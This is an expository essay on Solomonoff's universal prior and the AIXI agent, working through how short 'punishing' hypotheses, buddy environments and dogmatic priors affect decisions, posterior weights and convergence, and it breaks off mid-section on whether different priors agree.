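# Simplicity priors and adversarial hypotheses: when a short program can turn a decision by threatening one choice

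## What a simplicity prior is and how it guides a choice

A prior is an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with short descriptions. The best-known one comes from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. His method combines two old principles: Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, and Epicurus' principle, which is to keep every hypothesis that fits them. Under Solomonoff's prior, simple hypotheses start with most of the probability, but every complicated one has a little.

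That leniency towards complicated hypotheses creates a problem, because some programs reproduce every observation so far and then predict a terrible outcome for one particular future choice. Here, an adversarial hypothesis is one that fits the whole record and makes one choice look worse than it is. No past observation counts against such a hypothesis, so it can't simply be ruled out. Working out whether it matters takes some formal tools, most of which are simple.

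### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. Theorists of prediction mostly use monotone Turing machines, which have an input tape read in one direction, an output tape written in one direction, and a work tape for intermediate calculations. A monotone machine can't change a symbol once it is on the output tape, which suits output that represents a stream of observations.

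A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other machine's program. Given a code for machine T, followed by T's input, it produces the same output T would. It works as an interpreter, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the programming language in which to write hypotheses.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$ of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the chosen universal machine. A million zeros have a short description because a small loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. The description length of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

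Solomonoff's weighting gives a program of L bits the weight $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. But if every string of bits counted as a program, the $2^L$ strings of length L would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The solution is to require self-delimiting programs, which means that no program is the opening segment of another. If we toss a fair coin forever, the chance that the first L tosses spell out a given program of length L is $2^{-L}$. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different self-delimiting programs, since the shorter would then be the opening segment of the longer. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, reach this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

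Making a program self-delimiting adds few bits. For example, a 1,000-bit program can begin with its own length in binary, with each of the ten digits doubled and the pair 01 marking the end of the length. This adds 22 bits.

### The universal prior, written two ways

The first way is a weighted average over hypotheses:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here $x$ is a finite string of observations, $\nu(x)$ is the probability under hypothesis $\nu$ that the data begin with $x$, and the sum runs over every hypothesis whose probabilities some program can approximate from below.

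The second way needs no list of hypotheses. Fill the input tape of a universal machine U with coin flips, and ask how likely the output is to begin with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over minimal programs, where p is exactly the input that the machine has read by the time it writes the last symbol of x, and $\ell(p)$ is its length. Short programs contribute most of the sum because coin flips produce them more often. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that two sorts of program contribute. Some compute the string directly. Others, which they call samplers, contain the code for a probabilistic model and use the rest of the input as a source of randomness. The sum therefore includes hypotheses that involve chance, even though the machine is deterministic.

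It isn't obvious that the two formulas describe the same thing. The link, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, spell out, is that every program that produces output splits in exactly one way into a header naming some machine and the input for that machine. Group the terms of M by header. The flips that form the header pick out a hypothesis, with probability 2 to the minus header length, and the remaining flips run it. That is already a weighted mixture. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse: every such mixture, if a program can approximate its weights from below, is the random-bits prior of some universal machine. (On one fixed machine the two formulas can still disagree, though only by a bounded factor.)

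The mixture also gives every hypothesis a positive weight. No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$ for each $\nu$. A hypothesis with a 300-bit description starts with a tiny but nonzero weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, however silly or malicious its content.

All of these lengths depend on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose x has a short program on machine V, and someone wants to run it on machine U. They can write an interpreter for V in U's language and put it in front of the program. If the interpreter takes c bits, then

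$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

with the same c for every x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse bound. Changing the machine therefore changes description lengths by at most a constant.

The theorem sets no upper limit on that constant. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the weights two machines give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or roughly 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may be more than a theoretical nuisance in practice.

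### Bayes' rule on three programs

Bayes' rule revises the weights as data arrive. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. This is called conditioning, and the result is the hypothesis's posterior weight. For example, suppose there are only three programs, all unrealistically short.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after observing 00 |
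|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | zeros forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| B | 0 and 1 in alternation | 4 bits | 1/16 | 30.8% | 0% |
| C | four zeros, then ones forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The first observation is 0. All three programs output 0 there, so their shares don't change. The second observation is also 0. Program B outputs 1 at that position, which gives the actual observation probability zero, so B is permanently ruled out. Its share is divided between A and C in proportion to the shares they already had. Their ratio therefore stays at 8 to 1, where it started because C is three bits longer than A.

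A third and a fourth zero change nothing further. Program C keeps its 11.1% until the fifth bit, where A and C first differ, so the mixture gives probability 1/9 to that bit being a 1. A hypothesis that involves chance loses weight gradually instead of all at once. A fair-coin hypothesis, for example, would lose half its unscaled weight with every bit. Theorems show that the mixture's predictions become accurate in the long run, but a program like C can still hold its share until its output differs from A's.

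### From prediction to action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) moves from an observer that only watches to an agent that acts in repeated cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. The prior treats an environment as a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow each sequence of actions. Each hypothesis is still a program, but it now reads the agent's actions as it runs, and its output cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

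The usual way to add up rewards over an endless future is to discount them, multiplying the reward at step t by a factor $\gamma_t$ chosen so that all the factors have a finite sum. With $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, the first reward gets half of the total weight, the second gets a quarter, and all the rewards after the tenth step together get about a thousandth.

Without discounting, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can press a button, and only the first press gives a reward, equal to 1 − 1/t at step t. The agent should press eventually, but whichever step it picks, waiting one more step would give a larger reward.

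The value of a policy in an environment is the discounted reward it can expect there. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep every reward between 0 and 1 and divide by the sum of the remaining discount factors, so that values also lie between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't know its environment can average over the candidates. After history h, the value of policy $\pi$ under the whole mixture is

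$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}(h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

where $w_\nu(h)$ is the posterior weight of environment $\nu$. This is expected utility in its ordinary form, with reward in the role of utility: how good the outcome would be in each possible world, times the probability of that world.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent that follows the policy with the highest value under this mixture. It uses standard decision theory, as Hutter says of the case where the agent knows the true environment. His new step was to replace the known environment with the universal prior. When AIXI plans, it alternates, in time order, between maximising over its possible actions and averaging over the environment's possible responses. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) likens this to minimax search in games.

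AIXI is optimal in a limited sense. Genewein and colleagues write that other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. The prior is therefore quite important, and AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. No computer can run AIXI, because the universal prior is uncomputable. It serves as a definition of ideal behaviour, and its simplicity makes it useful for studying how a simplicity prior affects decisions.

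Suppose, for example, that two environments are consistent with the agent's history, with posterior weights 8/9 and 1/9, and the agent must go left or right. In the first environment, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.5. In the second, left is worth 0 and right is worth 0.5. Averaged over both environments, left is worth 8/9 × 0.6, or about 0.53, and right is worth 0.5, so the agent goes left. It would go right if the second environment had a probability above 1/6. An environment can therefore change the agent's choice even if the agent thinks it is probably not the true one.

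Some programs print a few symbols and then halt, or run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. These programs add weight to the data so far but not to any continuation of it, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1.

A set of probabilities with such a gap is called a semimeasure. The gap can be read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. Leike and Hutter treat semimeasures mainly as a technical trick and think the interpretation doesn't matter.

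The gap can still affect choices, because the standard value formula counts a missing future as zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a perilous environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discount factors $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3. An agent that uses this formula treats a program that stops producing output after a certain action the same as one that gives zero reward from then on.

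In the left-or-right case, the gloomier environment had a ninth of the probability and made left only 0.5 worse than right, which wasn't enough to change the choice. A program with a deliberate threat written into it may have a trillionth of the probability or far less, but its author can write in a penalty of any size if rewards don't have to stay between 0 and 1. Can a hypothesis that is so improbable, but short enough to count, decide what the agent does?

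## Write the punishing program and count its bits

How improbable such a hypothesis is depends on how many bits it takes to write, so it's worth writing one. Start with p, the shortest program that reproduces the agent's whole history. It is an ordinary model of the world. To turn it into a punishing program, put it inside a short wrapper that contains a switch, initially off. In every cycle the wrapper

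1. reads the agent's action and passes it to p;
2. turns the switch on if the trigger holds and the action is a;
3. outputs whatever p outputs if the switch is off, and a reward of −N if it is on.

The trigger can be any condition that a program can check from the history, such as reaching a certain cycle. Until the condition is met, the output is identical to p's. Once it is met, the switch stays on, and the agent gets −N in every cycle from then on.

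### Adding up the bits

The finished program has five parts: the wrapper's instructions, the trigger, the action a, the penalty N, and p itself. They need no separators. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains why: a machine can decode a self-delimiting codeword as soon as it reads the last bit. The lengths therefore simply add up:

$$\ell(p')=\ell(p)+K(\text{trigger})+K(a)+K(N)+c$$

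Here p′ is the punishing program and c is the length of the wrapper's instructions, which stay the same whatever the trigger, action and penalty are. Everything on the right except $\ell(p)$ counts as extra bits. Dividing the weight of p′ by the weight of p cancels $\ell(p)$:

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p')}}{2^{-\ell(p)}}=2^{-(\text{extra bits})}$$

The sum can overstate the cost, because it describes each part separately. By the chain rule in Bédard's notes, describing x and y together costs K(x) plus the cost of describing y to a machine that already has x and K(x), up to a constant. If the trigger is the first press of a red button, and the action to punish is pressing that button, then the program needs to name the button only once. So the sum is an upper bound on the extra bits, and the true weight may be somewhat higher than the formula gives. (No algorithm can compute K exactly, so in practice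 one picks an actual code for each part and counts its length. That also gives an upper bound.)

Theorists usually ignore constants like c. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) treats a constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of $2^{30}$. But a long wrapper can change a weight as much as a long interpreter can, so we have to count c when we compare a threat with an actual reward.

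The same paper contains a very similar construction for pure prediction, where there are no actions. Its wrapper runs p until it has printed n − 1 symbols, then prints a symbol other than the one that really comes next, and halts. The paper puts this wrapper around every program that fits the data, where the count above used only the shortest. Each copy is longer than its original by the same number of bits, so the copies together have a fixed fraction of the originals' total weight. This gives

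$$M(\bar{x}_n\mid x_{<n})\;\ge\;C\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$$

where $\bar{x}_n$ is the wrong symbol at position n, $x_{<n}$ is the data before it, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on either. For a sequence consisting only of ones, the paper also proves an upper bound of the same form. At least in that case, counting the bits of the obvious program gives roughly the right answer, and more ingenious programs don't add much.

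### What the trigger costs

If the trigger is a date, the program has to store the date. The Elias delta code is a standard self-delimiting code for positive integers. A typical number near 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, and the code uses 28 bits to write it: four zeros, five bits that give the number of digits, and the 19 digits after the leading 1. A simpler code that Bédard describes puts 19 zeros and a 1 in front of those 19 digits, which takes 39 bits. No code can get most numbers of this size much below 20 bits, because there are around a million of them and Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords there can be.

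Some dates take far fewer bits to specify. A program can specify step $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, by storing the exponent 20, which takes 9 bits in the delta code, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* calls such dates magic numbers and notes that Solomonoff's predictor gives doom a higher probability on day $2^{20}$ than on a comparable random day. The paper acknowledges that this looks odd, but compares it with the software failures that people anticipated for 1 January 2000. An observer who doesn't know exactly when the sequence began would also have to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the spikes in probability.

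A trigger can instead be an event, such as the first time the agent presses a certain button. The program then contains no date, so its length and weight are the same whether the agent first presses the button at step 10 or step 10 billion. Specifying an arbitrary date takes more bits as the date gets later, from about 16 near step 1,000 to 28 near step 1,000,000 and 38 near step 1 billion. The weights of programs with different dates must also add up to a finite total, so a program triggered at one particular late date usually has very little weight.

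*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a third trigger, the first departure from a chosen policy. For every environment, Leike constructs a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The copy has to contain a program for the policy, so the trigger adds about as many bits as it takes to describe the policy. "Always go left" is a very short policy, so punishing every departure from it, at every step, adds few bits. Punishing departures from a policy that takes a thousand bits to describe would add about a thousand bits.

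### Why a long history gives no protection

A long history keeps these programs in check when they store it, since a program has to get all of the history right before it can threaten anything. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* makes this point about theories built to fit evidence already in hand. Such a theory has to contain the evidence, which makes it more complex than a theory written from scratch, so the universal prior penalises it automatically.

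The punishing program avoids this penalty because it runs p, which already produces the history, instead of storing the history itself. Suppose that p is 10,000 bits long and reproduces a billion bits of observations. A program that listed the observations would be about a billion bits long, but the punishing program is only 10,000 bits plus the extra bits. Its weight relative to p is the same as it would be after a hundred observations, except that if the trigger is a date, a later date takes slightly more bits to write. If p involves chance, the wrapper copies its probabilities, so both programs assign the history the same probability.

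Better science doesn't help either, because if someone finds a shorter program than p that fits the same history, the same wrapper works on that program. The ratio of the weights stays the same because it depends only on what the wrapper has to specify.

### A 40-bit example

Suppose an agent has to choose between Left and Right. Under p, Right earns 1 and Left earns 0. The punishing program matches p on the whole history and on Left, but replaces the 1 for Right with a loss of N, where N is the total loss after any discounting.

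Suppose the punishing program has 40 extra bits, 30 for the switch and trigger and 10 for N. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real machine might well need more. If the trigger were an arbitrary date near step 1,000,000, specifying it would leave only 2 of the 30 bits for the switch, so it's easier to imagine that the trigger is the first time the agent goes Right.

The weight of the punishing program relative to p is then

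$$2^{-40}\approx 9\times 10^{-13}$$

or about one part in 1.1 trillion. If these were the only two hypotheses that fitted the history, the agent would give the punishing program almost exactly that probability. The result is quite sensitive to the assumed length: ten more bits would make it about a thousand times smaller, and ten fewer would make it about a thousand times larger. The size of N is much less constrained, because a program of a given length can compute numbers far larger than it could write out in binary.

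### Buddy environments

If we swap Left and Right in this program, it punishes Left instead and stays about the same length. Leike and Hutter use a similar program to show how much such programs can influence an agent that considers every computable environment.

Their target is a standard of good behaviour called Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that a policy which maximises expected reward under a mixture, as AIXI's does, is Pareto optimal. He regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Every environment in the mixture has a positive weight, so a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better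 somewhere would have a higher weighted average than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI's policy maximises that average.

Leike and Hutter prove that the condition excludes nothing: in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that some policy π were not. Then another policy, σ, would do at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. To do better anywhere, σ has to act differently from π at some point while there is still reward to gain. So there is a finite history h, consistent with both policies, after which they choose different actions. Now construct an environment that works as follows:

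- It replays the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent's next action is the one π takes after h, it gives a reward of 1 forever.
- If the next action is anything else, it gives a reward of 0 forever.

Leike and Hutter call this a buddy environment of π. Both policies earn the same rewards during the replay. Afterwards π gets the full reward at every step and σ gets nothing, so π leads by the sum of the remaining discount factors. For example, with discount factors $2^{-t}$ and a split at step 4, the lead is $1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + \cdots = 1/8$. This contradicts the assumption that σ does at least as well as π everywhere. The argument doesn't depend on any property of π, so it applies to every policy, including bad ones.

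In the example, always going Left earns nothing under p, while always going Right earns 1. But the class also contains an environment where going Left on the first move earns 1 forever and going Right earns 0 forever. Always going Right does worse there, so it does not Pareto-dominate always going Left.

The criterion still fails if exotic environments are excluded. A buddy environment only has to contain a finite history and one action, so it is computable even when the policy it favours is not. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. Leike extends the result to policies that choose their actions at random. Then π's lead over σ is the sum of the remaining discount factors, times the probability of reaching h, times how much more likely π is than σ to take the rewarded action. He concludes that Pareto optimality is useless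 as a standard for general agents.

The class is so large that, for any departure from any policy, it contains an environment where that departure is disastrous. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on how probable these environments are. A buddy environment that replays a long, irregular history might have a prior weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and still prevent one policy from Pareto-dominating another. An agent that considers all computable environments therefore has to use their weights to justify going Right, because it can't show that Right is at least as good in every one of them.

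## Condition on the history and see what survives

A punishing program copies p's predictions until its trigger, so a long run of ordinary experience can't wear it down. Bayes' rule makes this exact. After history h, the posterior weight of a hypothesis ν is

$$w_\nu(h)=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the prior weight, $\nu(h)$ is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h when the agent takes the actions in h, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the whole mixture gives to them. If we write this out for the punishing program p′ and for the ordinary model p, and divide one by the other, then $\xi(h)$ cancels:

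$$\frac{w_{p'}(h)}{w_p(h)}=\frac{w_{p'}}{w_p}\cdot\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}$$

Until the trigger, the last fraction is exactly 1, so the odds between the two programs stay where they started.

In the 40-bit example, the trigger is the first time the agent goes Right. Suppose the agent goes Left at every step and gets the reward of 0 that both programs predict. The table tracks the weight, relative to p, of the punishing program and, for comparison, of two other pessimistic hypotheses that start with the same weight.

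| Left steps so far | Punishes the first Right | Disaster on step 500, whatever the agent does | 1% chance of disaster at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |

A million uneventful steps are overwhelming evidence against a constant 1% risk per step, but if the agent never went Right during those steps, they give no evidence about what happens when it does.

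In absolute terms, the punishing program gains weight. Suppose p starts with 1% of the total weight and ends with nearly all of it because competing programs made wrong predictions. The punishing program's share rises by the same factor, from about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 9 × 10⁻¹³. It can't exceed $2^{-40}$ while p still fits the history, but ordinary experience moves it closer to that limit.

The agent can't expect to do better by its own calculations either. Leike points out that posterior weights form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If the punishing program has weight w, an agent about to go Right expects that weight to jump to 1 with probability w and fall to 0 with probability 1 − w, which averages to w. If the agent is about to go Left, the weight won't change.

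### Why the weight can't simply be zero

An agent that gives punishing programs a prior weight of zero can never come to believe one, because Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales weights. If such a program were true, the agent could lose N a thousand times in a row and still give it zero weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that any possible hypothesis, no matter how unlikely, needs a non-zero prior.

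Zero priors also cause trouble with much more ordinary hypotheses. Suppose someone draws balls from an infinite urn and starts with a uniform prior over the fraction of black balls, as Laplace did. After n black balls in a row, the probability that the next k are all black is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

After a million black balls, the chance that the next million are all black is only about one half. The chance that the next k are all black tends to 0 as k grows, so no number of black balls supports the claim that all of them are black. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuum of fractions and so gives zero to the fraction 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* fixes this by putting half of the prior on "all black". The probability of that hypothesis after n black balls is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which quickly approaches 1.

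The universal prior also gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, which is how an agent can become nearly certain that Right always gives a reward of 1. But "Right gives a reward of 1 until the thousandth try, and then a reward of −N" is also computable, so it gets a positive weight.

### What conditioning achieves

The universal prior still predicts very well. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities. Their total error is at most proportional to the description length of the true hypothesis.

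The proof is short if the true sequence α involves no chance. It starts from the inequality $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$, which is known as dominance. The true hypothesis has weight $2^{-K(\alpha)}$ and gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so the mixture gives at least $2^{-K(\alpha)}$ to the first n symbols, for every n. That probability is also the product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to each symbol in turn:

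$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\;\ge\;2^{-K(\alpha)}$$

Now take logarithms and use the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\bigr)\;\le\;K(\alpha)\ln 2$$

Each term on the left is 1 minus the probability that the mixture assigned to what actually came next. The sum is finite even over an endless sequence, so the terms must tend to 0. If the true hypothesis is 10,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 6,930.

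The same argument limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a predictor always picks the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. Whenever it is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the product above falls by at least half. The product starts at 1 and never falls below $2^{-K(\alpha)}$, so the predictor can make at most K(α) mistakes, as Leike notes.

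Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives Solomonoff's version for binary sequences that involve chance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

Here μ is the true distribution, $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences drawn from it, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on μ. The proof again starts from dominance, which limits the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) to K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. That logarithm is a sum of one term per symbol, and on average each term is at least twice the squared error at that symbol. If K(μ) is 10,000 bits and we ignore the constant, the expected number of steps in an infinite sequence where the mixture's probability is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 350,000.

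*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* shows that switching to any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant, and that for most μ, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

These theorems limit the number of errors but not when they happen. Under the total bound alone, a predictor that has been right for a million steps could still have most of its permitted errors ahead of it. A sharper result in the same paper bounds the remaining errors by roughly the length of the shortest description of μ given the data so far, plus K(n). For example, suppose every observation is the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors. After one observation, the sharper bound allows only a small constant number, because the image is now part of the data.

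Good predictions also lead to good decisions in one important setting. Suppose that a forecaster picks a prediction at each step, and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the prediction and on what happens. The forecaster always picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proves that the total expected loss $L_\xi$ is close to the loss $L_\mu$ of someone who knew the true distribution:

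$$\sqrt{L_\xi}-\sqrt{L_\mu}\;\le\;\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}$$

With K(μ) at 10,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 118. If the informed forecaster loses a million in total, the uninformed one loses at most about 1.25 million, or 25% more. If the informed forecaster loses 100 million, the uninformed one loses at most about 2.4% more.

Punishing programs don't change this result, but the forecaster has a much easier problem than the agent choosing between Left and Right. The forecast doesn't affect the sequence, and the forecaster sees the next symbol whatever the forecast was, so it can work out how any other forecast would have done. An agent that goes Left doesn't find out what reward it would have received for going Right.

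### Triggers that expire and triggers that wait

If a program predicts disaster on step 500 whatever the agent does, a quiet step 500 refutes it. Nelson Goodman's best-known puzzle about induction, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), has the same structure. Given a future date, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit the evidence, but they disagree about any emerald that nobody examines before the date.

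*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the philosophical problems that Solomonoff's theory ought to overcome, and states that the evidence supports green and grue equally. Any preference for green must therefore come from the prior. On an ordinary universal machine, a program for grue is a program for green plus a switch, a date and a second colour. If these additions take 40 bits, grue starts with about a trillionth of green's weight, and that ratio stays the same until the date arrives.

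That is a good reason to bet on green, but if the emeralds are still green after the date has passed, there is another version of grue with a later date. Goodman would also have objected to calling green the simpler predicate. If a language has basic words for "grue" and "bleen" (which swaps the two colours), its speakers need a date to define "green". In the terms used here, they have a different universal machine, and the invariance theorem limits the disagreement about simplicity to the length of an interpreter.

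A threat can also depend on both a date and an action. Suppose a program punishes going Right only on step 500, and the agent goes Left on that step. This doesn't refute the program, but from then on the program predicts exactly what p predicts, so it can keep its weight forever without affecting a choice. If the program instead punishes going Right on any step from 500 onwards, the threat remains until the agent goes Right on one of those steps.

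The program that punishes the first Right doesn't specify a date, so it fits the history for as long as the agent never chooses Right. Choosing Right once without punishment refutes it. But the programs that punish the second Right, the third, or any later one still fit the history.

### After n safe tries

Suppose the agent has gone Right n times and received 1 each time. This history rules out every program of the form "punish try m" with m up to n, but it is consistent with every one with a larger m. How much total weight do the remaining programs have?

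The Elias delta code makes this easy to calculate. If each program stores the number m in this code, the weights of all the possible numbers add up to exactly 1. The table shows how much of that total is left after various numbers of safe tries. (The rest of the wrapper multiplies every entry by the same small factor, which is about a billionth if it takes 30 bits.)

| Safe tries so far | Share left on all later tries | Share on the very next try |
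|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| 127 | 1/8 | 1/16,384 |
| 32,767 | 1/16 | about 1 in 17 million |
| 2,147,483,647 | 1/32 | about 1 in 4 trillion |

The agent quickly stops worrying about the next try. For most n, the universal prior also assigns the next try a probability of less than about 1/n. But the share left on all later tries halves only when the number of safe tries is roughly squared. Two billion safe tries remove less than 97% of the weight these programs started with.

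Laplace's uniform prior makes failure more likely than the universal prior does, both on the next try and eventually. After n successes, it gives failure on the next try a probability of 1/(n + 2) and eventual failure a probability of 1. Under the universal prior, the probability of any later punishment of this kind tends to 0. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the programs have a finite sum, so the total weight left after the first n programs becomes arbitrarily small as n grows.

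It does so extremely slowly. The delta code only stands in for the shortest programs, which can specify some enormous numbers in almost as few bits as $2^{20}$. A tower of a hundred 2s, each the exponent of the one below it, takes 11 bits for the number 100, plus a short instruction for building the tower. A program that punishes the agent on the try with that number will still have its full weight after any number of tries a physical agent could make.

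In fact, the remaining weight falls more slowly than any computable rate. To see why, take any computable function f that decreases to 0, however slowly, and let g(k) be the first try at which f has fallen to $2^{-k}$ or less. A program can find g(k) by computing f step by step, so it only has to store k and a fixed number of bits for f. Storing k takes about $\log_2 k + 2\log_2\log_2 k$ bits. Now consider any moment between try g(k − 1) and try g(k). By then f is at most $2^{-(k-1)}$, but the program that punishes try g(k) is still alive, and its weight is roughly

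$$\frac{2^{-c}}{k\,(\log_2 k)^2}$$

where c covers f and the rest of the wrapper. As k grows, $2^{-(k-1)}$ becomes negligible next to this. So even a single surviving program eventually outweighs f, and f was an arbitrary computable rate.

This slowness applies to the total weight of all later triggers, not to the next step alone. The error at the next step is large only at occasional simple numbers, as the earlier formula with $2^{-K(n)}$ for step n implies. Leike remarks that the mixture's error at each step t is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, where n is the simplest number no smaller than t. That can't be right for every t, because those lower bounds add up to infinity while the errors have a finite total.

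### The agent learns the value of what it does

The convergence theorem has a counterpart for agents, but it covers less than one might hope. Suppose an agent follows policy π in a true environment μ that belongs to the mixture, and let $h_t$ be its history after t steps. Then, with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

so the agent's estimate of how well π will do from here on approaches the truth. This is called on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a somewhat weaker version, for convergence on average, as Theorem 5.36 of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), and Leike strengthened it to convergence with probability 1.

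Leike's proof relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ, the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to any future event tends to 0 as data accumulate, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future. This is called merging of opinions. Dominance guarantees the condition, because ξ gives every event at least a fixed fraction of its probability under μ. If rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under μ and ξ can't differ by more than the largest difference in probability, so they converge too.

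The same policy π appears on both sides of the formula. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. An agent can therefore estimate the value of its own policy perfectly even when that policy is far from the best one available.

For example, suppose that Left gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. In the true environment Right gives 0.6 at every step, but the agent assigns a weight of 1/5 to an environment where the first Right reduces every later reward to 0. The agent values going Right from now on at 4/5 × 0.6, or 0.48 per step, so it goes Left. Both environments give 0.5 for Left, so observing that reward doesn't change the weights, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. It loses 0.1 per step forever because it never corrects its estimate of Right, even though its predictions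 for Left are accurate from the start.

The penalty deters even a patient agent because it is permanent. If the agent lost only a single reward by choosing Right, a patient agent would try it once, since it could then gain 0.1 at every later step. When one wrong move ruins everything afterwards, the agent cannot use what it learns. Whether an agent should test such actions anyway is a question about exploration.

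A weight of 1/5 is much larger than any weight that results from adding 40 bits to p. But some universal machines give a punishing environment at least that much weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior depends on the same constancy to keep an agent on a chosen policy.

### Do different priors agree in the end?

Bayesians often defend their priors by saying that people with different priors will come to agree given enough data. Merging of opinions seems to make this precise. Any two of the standard universal priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, so two predictors using them on the same computable sequence will eventually make nearly the same forecasts. The exact weight a punishing program had at the start would then not matter.

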